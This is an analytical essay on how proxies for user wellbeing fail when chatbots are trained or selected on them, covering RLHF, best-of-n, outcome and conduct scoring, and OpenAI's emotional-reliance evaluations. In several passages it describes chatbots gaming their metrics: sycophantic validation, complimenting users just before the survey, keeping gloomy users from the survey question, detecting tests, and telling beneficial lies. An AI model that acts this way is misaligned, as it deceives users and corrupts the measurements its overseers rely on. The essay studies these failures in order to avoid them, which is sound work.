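# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures of chatbot wellbeing objectives

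## Wellbeing objectives for chatbots and the four ways a proxy can fail

A wellbeing objective is a measurable stand-in for how well a chatbot's users are doing. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) uses it as a target when training the model or choosing between versions of it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers to offer a mode built around such a target, because the usual targets favor replies that please people in the moment over replies that serve them in the long run. But providers cannot observe a person's wellbeing directly, so they have to measure something else in its place, called a proxy. Such proxies can fail when used as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a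 target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

Suppose a provider asks users at the end of each conversation whether they feel better than when they started, on a scale from one to five, and trains the chatbot to earn high ratings. A woman writes in about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot could tell her that her sister behaved badly, or it could ask what each of them said before the shouting began. She would honestly give the first reply a five and the second a three, but the second makes it more likely that the sisters will be speaking again by the end of the month. Training on her ratings pushes the chatbot towards the first reply, even though the question was sensible and nobody cheated.

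A proxy can also fail in other ways that look similar from the outside but need different repairs. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They had economic regulation, public policy and machine learning in mind, but their models apply to chatbots with little change.

### How a score changes a chatbot

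An answer on a five-point scale does nothing by itself. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on training language models from human feedback, sets out the usual route from judgements to a changed model. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks, since people could hardly judge every reply that the chatbot writes during training. The reward model gives each reply a single number r, and a standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952) ties the numbers to the picks:

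P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, people pick A half the time. If A's score is higher by one, they pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by two, about 88%. Lambert calls this only a useful approximation.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards the replies that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the algorithm maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They do this because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these methods can change a model so much that it performs worse on inputs unlike those it met in training. For the provider with the feel-better question, the reward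 model learns from many thousands of answers to score replies highly when they side with the user, and the chatbot then sides with users more often, without any engineer having written that as an instruction.

Providers commonly take two shortcuts. The first is to replace the trained reward model with a judge model, an ordinary language model that grades replies against written criteria. Judge models tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests designed for reward models, according to Lambert, but they cost less to set up, and developers use them widely. The second is to replace reinforcement learning with rejection sampling, in which the provider generates perhaps ten to thirty replies per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and trains the chatbot to imitate the replies it kept.

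A provider that uses a wellbeing score to choose between release candidates has a wellbeing objective, even if it never trains on that score. When it shows version A to half its users and version B to the other half, then ships whichever gets more ratings of five, it is selecting on the score. Anderson and colleagues list A/B tests alongside training from human feedback among the "optimization loops" that centre on measures of engagement. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recounts that A/B testers preferred the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew three days after its release because the model would validate nearly anything.

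### What the score stands in for

"Wellbeing" can mean mood, life satisfaction or functioning, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. Mood is how pleasant the last hour felt. Life satisfaction is a person's verdict on their life as a whole. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire from 1985, measures this. Functioning is whether someone sleeps, works, keeps up friendships and makes progress on what matters to them. Anderson and colleagues lean towards functioning, and their examples show why mood alone isn't enough. A woman in labor may be in great pain and extremely happy. Someone scrolling through social media with a bag of snacks may enjoy it and know that it does them no good. People also get used to things, so a better mood tonight may make no difference in a month. The goal here is the user's wellbeing over weeks or longer. Life satisfaction and functioning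 both fit that goal, whereas mood is at best a sign of them.

A provider can choose from roughly four kinds of proxy for that goal. An approval rating is a user's immediate judgement of a reply or a conversation, such as a thumbs-up. The feel-better question also belongs in this category because, although it is about the user rather than the chatbot, the user answers it while the conversation is still on the screen. A usage measure is computed from behavior in the product, such as how long a conversation lasts or whether the user returns the next day, so the provider doesn't need to ask users anything.

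A conduct score grades a reply against rules that experts have approved. Anderson and colleagues suggest markers that psychology links to wellbeing, such as whether a reply helps the user hold an ambiguous situation open instead of resolving it too early; a judge model could mark every reply for that. They add that someone would first have to check the markers against outcomes that matter. An outcome report, finally, is the user's own account of how life is going, days or weeks after the conversation. A provider might send the Satisfaction with Life Scale a fortnight after a conversation about a divorce, and compare the answers of people who had talked to different versions of the chatbot. (Training on answers that arrive so late raises problems of its own.)

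Proxies that are easier to collect tend to be less closely tied to users' wellbeing. Approval ratings can arrive in great numbers within seconds of a reply, while outcome reports arrive weeks later and only from users who bother to respond. Acting on advice is about as strong a form of approval as there is, yet Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI system without any improvement in their wellbeing.

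### Noise, extremes and interventions

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a "regulator" who wants a system to end up in a good state. Each state has a value G under the regulator's goal, but the regulator cannot see G and instead uses a metric M, accepting only states where M exceeds a threshold. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization breaks the statistical relationship between G and M. Here, the provider is the regulator, the states are ways the chatbot might behave with its users, G is the users' wellbeing over the coming weeks, and M is the score the provider has chosen.

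In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has noise that raised its score, so selecting on M selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the expected shortfall when goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. For every point by which the chosen state exceeds the average on M, it is expected to exceed the average on G by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) points. If half of the variance in the score is noise, a candidate that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. If a provider tests twenty versions of its chatbot on a few thousand users each and ships the one with the best feel-better average, the winner is likely to be a good version that also happened to get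 users who were having a good week. This is regressional failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as the most fundamental of the four, since every inexact metric has it.

Extremal failure needs no bad luck. It occurs when optimization reaches behavior unlike anything on which the provider ever checked the proxy. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the taxonomy by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with basketball. Height goes with skill at the game, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant split the class in two. Sometimes the provider's picture of the relation was only ever an approximation, good in the middle of the range, where the terms that it leaves out are small; further out those terms take over. They call this model insufficiency. In the other variant, a change of regime, the relation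 itself is different beyond some point:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

If y is much lower than x, the goal drops as the score crosses a, and nothing the provider observed below a would have revealed the drop. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Suppose that, in a chatbot provider's logs, users who got warmer replies also reported better weeks. Those logs include reassuring chatbots and brusque ones, but hardly any that agree with everything a person says for six weeks. Enough training on warmth will produce a chatbot that does this, and the logs contain little evidence of how it affects users. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with answer length. If longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the reward model will keep scoring them higher after extra length has stopped helping.

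In both of those classes, the provider only selects. Causal failure occurs when the provider intervenes, and it can occur even if the provider understands the existing relationships perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses an accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills, but puts up so many that the wind changes. The failure depends on which of three places in the causal chain the provider intervenes at.

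The proxy and the goal can share a cause. Sleep is plausibly one, because people who slept well feel better at the end of a conversation and also have better months. Suppose the provider gets its chatbot to send everyone to bed by midnight. That may do a lot of good, but once everyone sleeps equally well, the remaining differences between users' answers come from other things, mostly error. The score is then a worse guide to the next improvement than it was to this one.

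In another case, an intermediary lies between the goal and the proxy. When a person's last few weeks have gone well, they are in a good mood, and the mood leads them to give a high answer. If a provider has the chatbot close every conversation with a joke, the joke lifts their mood directly, and the answers go up without the weeks getting any better.

Finally, the provider can change only the metric. For example, it could raise the average score on the feel-better question by showing it only to users who have just typed "thank you". A product team could do this fraudulently, or for an innocent reason such as not wanting to pester people who are upset.

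### When somebody responds to the metric

In adversarial failure, an agent other than the regulator causes the proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two families. In the first, the agent has its own aims and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is the error. An agent with the goal G_A can choose its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, and favor states that score high on it. When the regulator then selects for high M_R, it also selects for high X, and among the states the agent has prepared, high X comes with what the agent wanted. For example, a provider might host chatbot characters made by outside companies and promote those with the best feel-better scores. A company that knows this can design a character that delights users while they are rating it and sells subscriptions the rest of the time.

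The second family is the one that matters most for training. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the cobra effect, after a story (possibly only a story) about colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people started to breed them. Here the regulator itself creates the incentive. It adds its metric to whatever the agent was already after:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

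The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored and acts on it. A chatbot that the provider trains on its own score closely matches this model. The chatbot's earlier tendencies take the place of the old goal, the score is added to them, and training strengthens any behavior that raises the score. This can happen without malice, as it did with the cobra breeders, and even without intentions, as long as training has made the score-raising behavior more likely. For example, after many rounds of training, a chatbot might tend to compliment users just before the feel-better question appears, and to end conversations quickly with people who sound gloomy, so that fewer of them reach the question. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) bases its experiments on this kind of worry, using simulated users of a therapy chatbot who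 want the therapist to validate their feelings.

Manheim and Garrabrant use a footnote about school grades to distinguish causal from adversarial failure by who acts. A teacher's altering of test scores is metric manipulation, and therefore causal failure, if the teacher is the regulator, but it is adversarial failure if the teacher is an agent who answers to a regulator.

A provider that moves its own survey question clearly commits a causal error, and a chatbot that keeps gloomy users away from the question is clearly an adversarial case. Training may also teach the chatbot to end on a joke, which is harder to classify because the paper's cobra effect, read strictly, would include that habit too. One test is whether the behavior depends on the measurement. If the chatbot jokes just as much when no question is coming, the provider has in effect used training to intervene on mood, and the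 failure is best treated as causal. If the jokes cluster right before the question, or would move if the provider moved it, the chatbot is acting on the measurement and the failure is adversarial. This also explains why capability matters more for adversarial failures than for the other classes. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to show any adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warned in 2022 that their results might not hold once models were strong enough.

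### Is the taxonomy any good?

One criticism of the taxonomy is that regressional failure hardly counts as a Goodhart failure. If the metric M is the goal G plus well-behaved noise, the state with the highest M is still the best bet, and the metric is exactly as imperfect after optimization as it was before. Gao and colleagues make a point that supports this criticism. With independent normal noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score, so something else must explain a true score that rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime where increasing the proxy strictly decreases the true reward, and purely regressional failure with this kind of noise never reaches that regime.

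I think the complaint is right about noise that follows a normal distribution and wrong as a general claim.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They separate a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Earlier formal results assumed that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption, which matters for wellbeing scores because people who are doing badly may well answer wellbeing questions differently from people who are doing fine. Even under the weak form, a provider can expect the gain on its dashboard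 to be larger than the gain its users got.

The other complaint is that the adversarial class seems too broad. The other three classes describe statistical or causal relations, while this one only requires an agent to be involved, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that agents can produce any of the earlier effects. For example, breeding cobras to collect a bounty on them is metric manipulation by someone other than the person who set the bounty. This overlap makes real cases hard to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*Regards deceiving powerful people as adversarial, but simply agreeing more with anyone of high status as seemingly closer to regressional.

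The four classes are still useful because each needs a different check. For regressional failure, which comes from noise, the provider can collect more data or add a second measure whose errors are independent of the first. For extremal failure, it can collect data from the new range of behavior or stop optimizing earlier. To find a causal failure, it has to run an experiment that raises the proxy and measures the effect on the goal. Adversarial failure deserves its own class, even though its boundaries are unclear, because an agent can respond to any of these checks.

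### How hard the provider pushes

The damage from any of these failures depends on optimization pressure, which is how far selection or training moves the chatbot from its starting behavior towards high scores. Best-of-n is the easiest method to reason about. The chatbot drafts n replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The pressure increases with n, starting from n = 1, where the chatbot's behavior doesn't change.

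Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved a chatbot from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of a reply's probability under the optimized chatbot divided by its probability under the original, averaged over replies that the optimized chatbot produces. The KL is zero if the two chatbots are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, researchers long treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible replies, equally likely, so the KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For replies of ordinary length, each of which is very improbable, the formula can be a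 good approximation as long as n is not too large. The paper also bounds the win rate, which is how often the selected reply outscores a single ordinary draw.

| n | KL, at most (nats) | Average rise in a chosen reply's probability, at most | Win rate on the proxy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 times | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 377 times | 99.9% |

The third column converts the KL back into a ratio, expressed as a geometric average. Going from 64 to 1,024 drafts barely raises the win rate but still moves the chatbot much further from where it started.

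The same KL, say five nats, represents different amounts of optimization pressure under different methods, which seriously limits its use as a yardstick. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. Best-of-n searches close to the original chatbot, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step. Drift unrelated to the score also adds KL without adding pressure, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a chatbot's behavior a good deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues found a closer match between the methods when they used the proxy score itself as the yardstick.

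By any of these measures, best-of-4 on a feel-better score is mild optimization and a long reinforcement learning run is strong optimization. A/B tests are harder to place. A single test between two candidates is very weak optimization, similar to best-of-2 over whole models. But a provider that runs one every week for a year makes about fifty such choices, each starting from the last winner, and in that respect the sequence is more like reinforcement learning than a single choice from a large batch.

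## The case for training on long-term outcomes

A provider that doesn't choose a wellbeing objective still trains its chatbot on something, usually approval ratings. Anderson and colleagues argue that approval then becomes a measure of wellbeing by default, and a poor one. When people ask for advice about their lives, a provider that trains on approval assumes that what pleases them now will also be good for them later. On this view, a provider that waits for a perfect measure continues to train on approval while it waits.

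The proposed wellbeing mode would be widely accessible, but users would have to opt into it. It is meant for relationships, habits and hard decisions. Under the proposal, immediate preference would remain the objective for coding or summarizing, because users can judge those results straight away. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them.

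There is fairly good evidence that users can approve of a chatbot that doesn't benefit them. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that such models can leave people less aware of their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked faster with AI at first but slowly lost expertise. Approval ratings from the first month would have reflected the faster work but missed the loss of expertise.

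None of this shows that training on later outcomes would close the gap, and recommender systems are a reason for caution. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms moved from optimizing for clicks and likes to optimizing for "long-term value", which in practice mostly meant retention. Retention covers a longer period, but it is still a measure of usage, and people also keep coming back to things they are addicted to. Anderson and colleagues want providers to lengthen the horizon and also to measure different things, such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's own goals.

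### Three signals, from cheap to expensive

The main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose she asks most evenings whether the man she is seeing has lost interest, because he ignores her for a day and then sends a warm message. The chatbot replies that he is probably just busy and that she shouldn't overthink it. That may well be true, and she rates the reply highly. No single reply is a mistake, so a test that scores replies one at a time won't penalize any of them. After six weeks, though, she may have put off thinking honestly about the relationship forty times.

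The easiest signal to collect that could catch this is a conduct score based on per-turn behavioral markers. A judge model could check whether a reply leaves the ambiguity open, invites her to consider his perspective, and comforts her without endorsing her reading of events. The score is available immediately, so the developer knows which reply produced it. But until researchers have validated the markers, a provider that trains on them is assuming that they reflect what helps people.

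A value model takes more work to build. The provider collects conversations with known outcomes, such as how much regret users reported two months later, and trains a model to predict that outcome from an unfinished conversation. If the model predicts more regret after the chatbot reassures a user for a tenth evening, the training algorithm can lower the reward for the replies that raised the prediction, without waiting two months for the outcome.

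The most expensive signal to collect is a direct comparison of whole trajectories, in which the provider prefers conversations that ended in lower regret or greater clarity to those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner." Nobody has to work out which evening mattered, but at ten replies an evening for six weeks, a single answer about regret has to serve as the signal for 420 replies. With ordinary preference data, one person can compare two replies to the same message, but nobody can live through the same six weeks twice. The two trajectories will usually belong to different people, with different partners and different luck, so the provider needs a great many of them to detect the chatbot's effect.

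### What shaping can do

Anderson and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, for turning a late outcome into feedback on individual replies. Let Φ(s) be the value model's forecast for the conversation so far. Each reply moves the conversation from state s to state s′ and earns a bonus:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and it is simplest to take it as 1. Suppose the forecast of a good outcome is 0.5 after the user's opening message, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 after the chatbot's next three replies. The bonuses are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, so the second reply takes the blame for the dip. When the real outcome R arrives, the algorithm adds it and subtracts the last forecast:

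0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 + R − 0.7 = R − 0.5

The total differs from the real outcome only by the opening forecast, which the chatbot couldn't influence. The bonuses therefore can't change which way of conversing scores highest, even if the forecasts are poor. They only help the algorithm find it sooner. This is what Anderson and colleagues mean when they say shaping adds no new optimum.

They also make clear that shaping doesn't specify the goal. If R is the wrong outcome, or the right outcome measured too early, shaped training will optimize for it just as efficiently.

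Another problem is that the guarantee holds only if R is observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies that no user receives, so nobody can report how things turned out. The provider could train on live conversations and wait for R, or leave R out and reward the forecasts alone. Without R, the total reward is the last forecast minus the first, 0.2 in the example. The chatbot then earns reward for whatever raises the value model's forecast, which makes the value model another proxy that training can exploit.

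### A simulation of loneliness

A simulation makes it easier to study whether the choice of target matters over time. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, presented at ICLR 2026) simulates a user whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to a second variable, accumulated harm. The paper compares agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The agents trained on engagement learned policies that prioritized immediate relief and did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

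Invented numbers show how such a trap can work. Suppose a user's loneliness starts at 5 on a ten-point scale. An evening of comfort lowers it by 2 until morning and adds 0.05 to a running total of harm, and each morning loneliness rises by that total. Encouragement to ring a friend lowers it by only 0.5 and does no harm. Comfort gives more relief on any given evening, but after ten evenings of it the user wakes up at 7.75, and an eleventh lowers that only to 5.75, which is lonelier than they were at the start.

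The assumption that comfort does harm is plausible for some people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes research in which companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly for people who already have little support. Denton and colleagues cite work in which companions reduced chronic loneliness among people with moderate social networks. A harm term with the same size and sign for everyone would not capture this difference.

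More important for the dispute over training, a simulation stores wellbeing as a number, so its designers can reward an agent for it directly. No provider can do this. Adorno and colleagues' result is good evidence that engagement can be the wrong target when comfort causes harm later, but it doesn't show whether a measured substitute for wellbeing would be the right one. To test that, they would need to train another agent only on what simulated users report about their loneliness some weeks later, with some reports wrong and many missing.

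### Flourishing as a target

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for treating human flourishing as a technical target. Its contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. The paper argues that preventing harm gives a chatbot a minimum standard but no goal, and that a model can obey every prohibition and still do slow damage over months of use. It suggests that aiming for flourishing might steer models away from sycophancy and similar faults without a separate repair for each. It supports this by analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths has also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The hypothesis is interesting, but the analogy is weak evidence of how language models respond to training.

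For training, they call for data from very long interactions, so that models learn to resist a user's momentary preference when it conflicts with a goal the user has stated. Since such data is hard to collect, they also want short-term signs that predict long-term flourishing. One is whether a person feels more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Another is whether the chatbot helps someone finish a task while building the skills to do it alone. If a user drafts ten difficult emails with the chatbot and writes the eleventh without it, that would be a success by the second sign but a lost session by a usage measure.

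But Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that flourishing is too varied to reduce to a single reward signal. A system that maximized happiness or productivity alone could distort the lives it was supposed to improve, since good lives may include struggle and even suffering. Anderson and colleagues likewise want separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. Separate targets make the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets, such as when training favors a candid reply over a comforting one.

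Outcome training especially needs a limit on dishonesty. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, favor grading advice by its results, such as whether a relationship recovers, but they point out that grading only by outcomes can't distinguish honest advice from a beneficial lie. The chatbot might tell the woman in the romantic example, without evidence, that the man has lost interest. She moves on, sleeps better and reports great clarity. Kazeev and Phan conclude that honesty has to be a constraint on the chatbot that no improvement in outcomes can override.

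Some proposals would put outside pressure on providers. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* (amandango) describes a tool that asks people after each interaction how it affected them and publicly ranks AI applications on the answers. The questions cover feelings, psychological needs (such as whether the user felt more able to make their own choices) and whether the user achieved what they came for. The tool uses several kinds of question because each may catch effects that the others miss. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* similarly argues for measuring wellbeing without first agreeing on a definition, as long as nobody mistakes the measure for wellbeing itself. It also suggests that language models could interview users about how a product affects them.

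The dashboard's stated aim is long-term wellbeing, but it relies on reports collected right after the interaction because years of follow-up are so hard to get. These reports are still approval ratings, although the questions are better. Asking several questions at once doesn't help much if the same passing mood affects every answer.

### Infeasible, intrusive, paternalistic?

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers will be sparse and biased. They argue that the alternative, optimizing for engagement and retention, also shapes people's lives in the long run, without anyone auditing the effects. They would begin with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Providers would first use the answers for evaluation, and would train on them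 only after somebody had validated them.

This is a good answer to anyone who defends approval because it is easy to measure, but a weaker defense of training on outcomes. Denton and colleagues, who share the aim, note that diary and panel studies scale poorly and that it is hard to trace an outcome to a particular model behavior when so much else is going on in a person's life. A provider could also accept everything Anderson and colleagues say about approval and still use the follow-ups only for evaluation.

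On privacy, they want providers to collect as little data as possible, with consent and built-in protections. But more revealing data is also more useful. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that transcripts alone can't establish whether a chatbot is safe for people's mental health, because similar words can reflect very different states of mind. It calls for data on how certain users felt afterwards and how they slept, and proposes that consenting users donate transcripts that researchers can link to health outcomes. That may be reasonable for a clinical study, but routinely collecting such data to train a consumer product would be far more intrusive than collecting thumbs-up ratings.

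Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and can overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels still steer people, and want those audited too. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has authorized to serve their own higher-order goals from goals that someone else has defined for them.

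Opting in only partly solves this problem, since a user who chooses a coach has agreed to be challenged but may never have considered how the provider weighs achievement against friendship. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities set their own targets, which respects people more but makes training harder. Outcome reports are already scarce, and the provider can't simply pool those of a user who wants serenity with those of one who wants a promotion.

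### What the argument assumes about the proxy

Training on long-term outcomes works only if users' delayed answers still track their wellbeing after the chatbot has been trained to improve those answers. Low regret must go with wellbeing in the new kinds of conversation that training produces, as well as in today's. Despite errors in self-reports, the answers must also carry enough information about the chatbot's effect for training to distinguish it from everything else that happened that month. Finally, the chatbot must not be able to improve the answers more easily by other means, such as influencing how users later fill in the survey, than by improving their lives.

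Regret may be a poor measure even before training begins, because people can only regret effects they have noticed. After two weeks, the reassured woman may report no regret, since she still believes that he is busy. Another user, whose chatbot pressed her to look honestly at the same signals, may be in the middle of a breakup and wish she had never asked. A survey at six months might well find the reverse. If the provider chooses the two-week survey because the answers come sooner, its long-term mode will learn to reassure users.

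## The case for training on conduct that experts approve

A therapist reading the reassured woman's transcripts might have spotted the problem by the fourth evening, long before any survey did. Training on conduct scores relies on that kind of judgement, so nobody has to find out how the user's life went. Similarly, a driving examiner fails a candidate for not checking the mirror, even if no cyclist was there.

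### Why grade the reply

A judge model can grade all 420 replies in the six-week example and name the rule each bad reply broke. It can also grade practice replies generated during reinforcement learning, which have no outcomes because they never reach a user. A rule against posing as a substitute for the user's friends applies equally to practice and real replies.

People can also read written criteria and argue about them, which makes flaws easier to find. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings gives a number without a reason, so a flaw in it may go unnoticed for a long time. One flaw in HealthBench, a test that grades health advice against written criteria, was that longer answers had more chances to satisfy a criterion. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests), OpenAI gives raw scores of 64.2 for GPT-5.1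 and 63.1 for GPT-5, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters against GPT-5's 2,904. After OpenAI subtracts a length penalty, GPT-5.1 drops to 50.9, below GPT-5's 57.7.

The fix is imperfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol lost 3.8 points on the adjusted score after its answers became about 45% shorter, and notes that answers this short fall outside the range used to calibrate the penalty. Still, the card discloses both the problem and the attempted fix.

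Conduct training needs no follow-up data on users either, although a provider will probably still want real conversations to work out which rules it needs. It also doesn't directly reward the chatbot for changing what people report. Telling the woman that regret is a waste of energy might improve her answer to a survey about regret, but a rule about leaving ambiguity open wouldn't reward it. A capable model might still learn to please the judge, for instance by recognizing when it is being tested, but it would gain nothing by influencing her survey answers.

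### How OpenAI wrote the rules

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT is the main public example, and it followed a period of training on users' approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the company showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. It also cites a *New York Times* report that daily and weekly return rates became the decisive measures of success. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), however, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. It also admitted that parts of a model's safety training can degrade over a long conversation.

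OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) came out two months later. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which is attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI first maps the possible harms, begins to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research, and asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies. It then retrains the model and changes the product, measures again, and repeats the work where needed.

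The rules are in detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies, which describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the model's ideal and undesired behavior. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A grader can check for each of these without knowing anything else about the user.

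More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, while others analyzed or rated different models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI then used the taxonomies to train the model and to track how well it behaved before and after release.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the automated grades served as rewards in training or whether the model learned mainly by imitating good replies. The difference affects optimization pressure, because reinforcement learning against a grader can reinforce any reply that scores well, including those scored well by mistake. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says only that it works through many examples of how its published behavior rules apply and teaches the model how to respond to signs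 of mental health challenges.

### What the scores show

OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance in October 2025.

| Who judged | Models compared | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated graders | GPT-5 of August 15 and of October 3 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Compliance rose from 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians | GPT-4o and the new GPT-5 | 507 replies in difficult conversations | 42% fewer undesired answers |
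| OpenAI's estimate from real use | GPT-5 before and after the update | Recent ChatGPT traffic | About 80% fewer non-compliant replies |

Across the three subject areas, clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability. Two raters who each tossed a coin would agree half the time.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the unrounded automated scores, 0.507 and 0.976. Language models graded the replies and passed any that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a reply can pass without being any good. OpenAI also built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. This lowers the older model's score, and almost any different model would probably do somewhat better on them.

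Failures fell by about 95% in the automated evaluation, 80% in real use and 42% according to the clinicians. These figures can't establish that the gains shrink as the judge gets closer to what matters, as they would under Goodhart's law, because they come from different samples and the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. The older baseline alone doesn't explain the clinicians' smaller figure. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so a comparison with GPT-4o should show a larger improvement, other things being equal. Perhaps the clinicians were stricter or saw harder cases, or perhaps the model had learned something that satisfied the automated graders but not the clinicians. To find out, clinicians would have to grade both versions of GPT-5 on the conversations that the automated graders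 used.

The estimate from real use is also weak because the events it counts are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.03% of messages indicate heightened attachment, and points out that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a good deal. It adds that any system sensitive enough to find such conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

### Scores since then

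OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard pre-release tests since GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes newer tests in which simulated users respond to what the chatbot writes. These have been useful where older tests had stopped distinguishing between models. The score is now the percentage of all the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with one harmful reply out of forty would score 97.5%, so the new scores are not comparable with the 97% from October 2025.

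They also don't rise steadily. In the July 2026 card, OpenAI gives these results for emotional reliance:

| Model | Compliant messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

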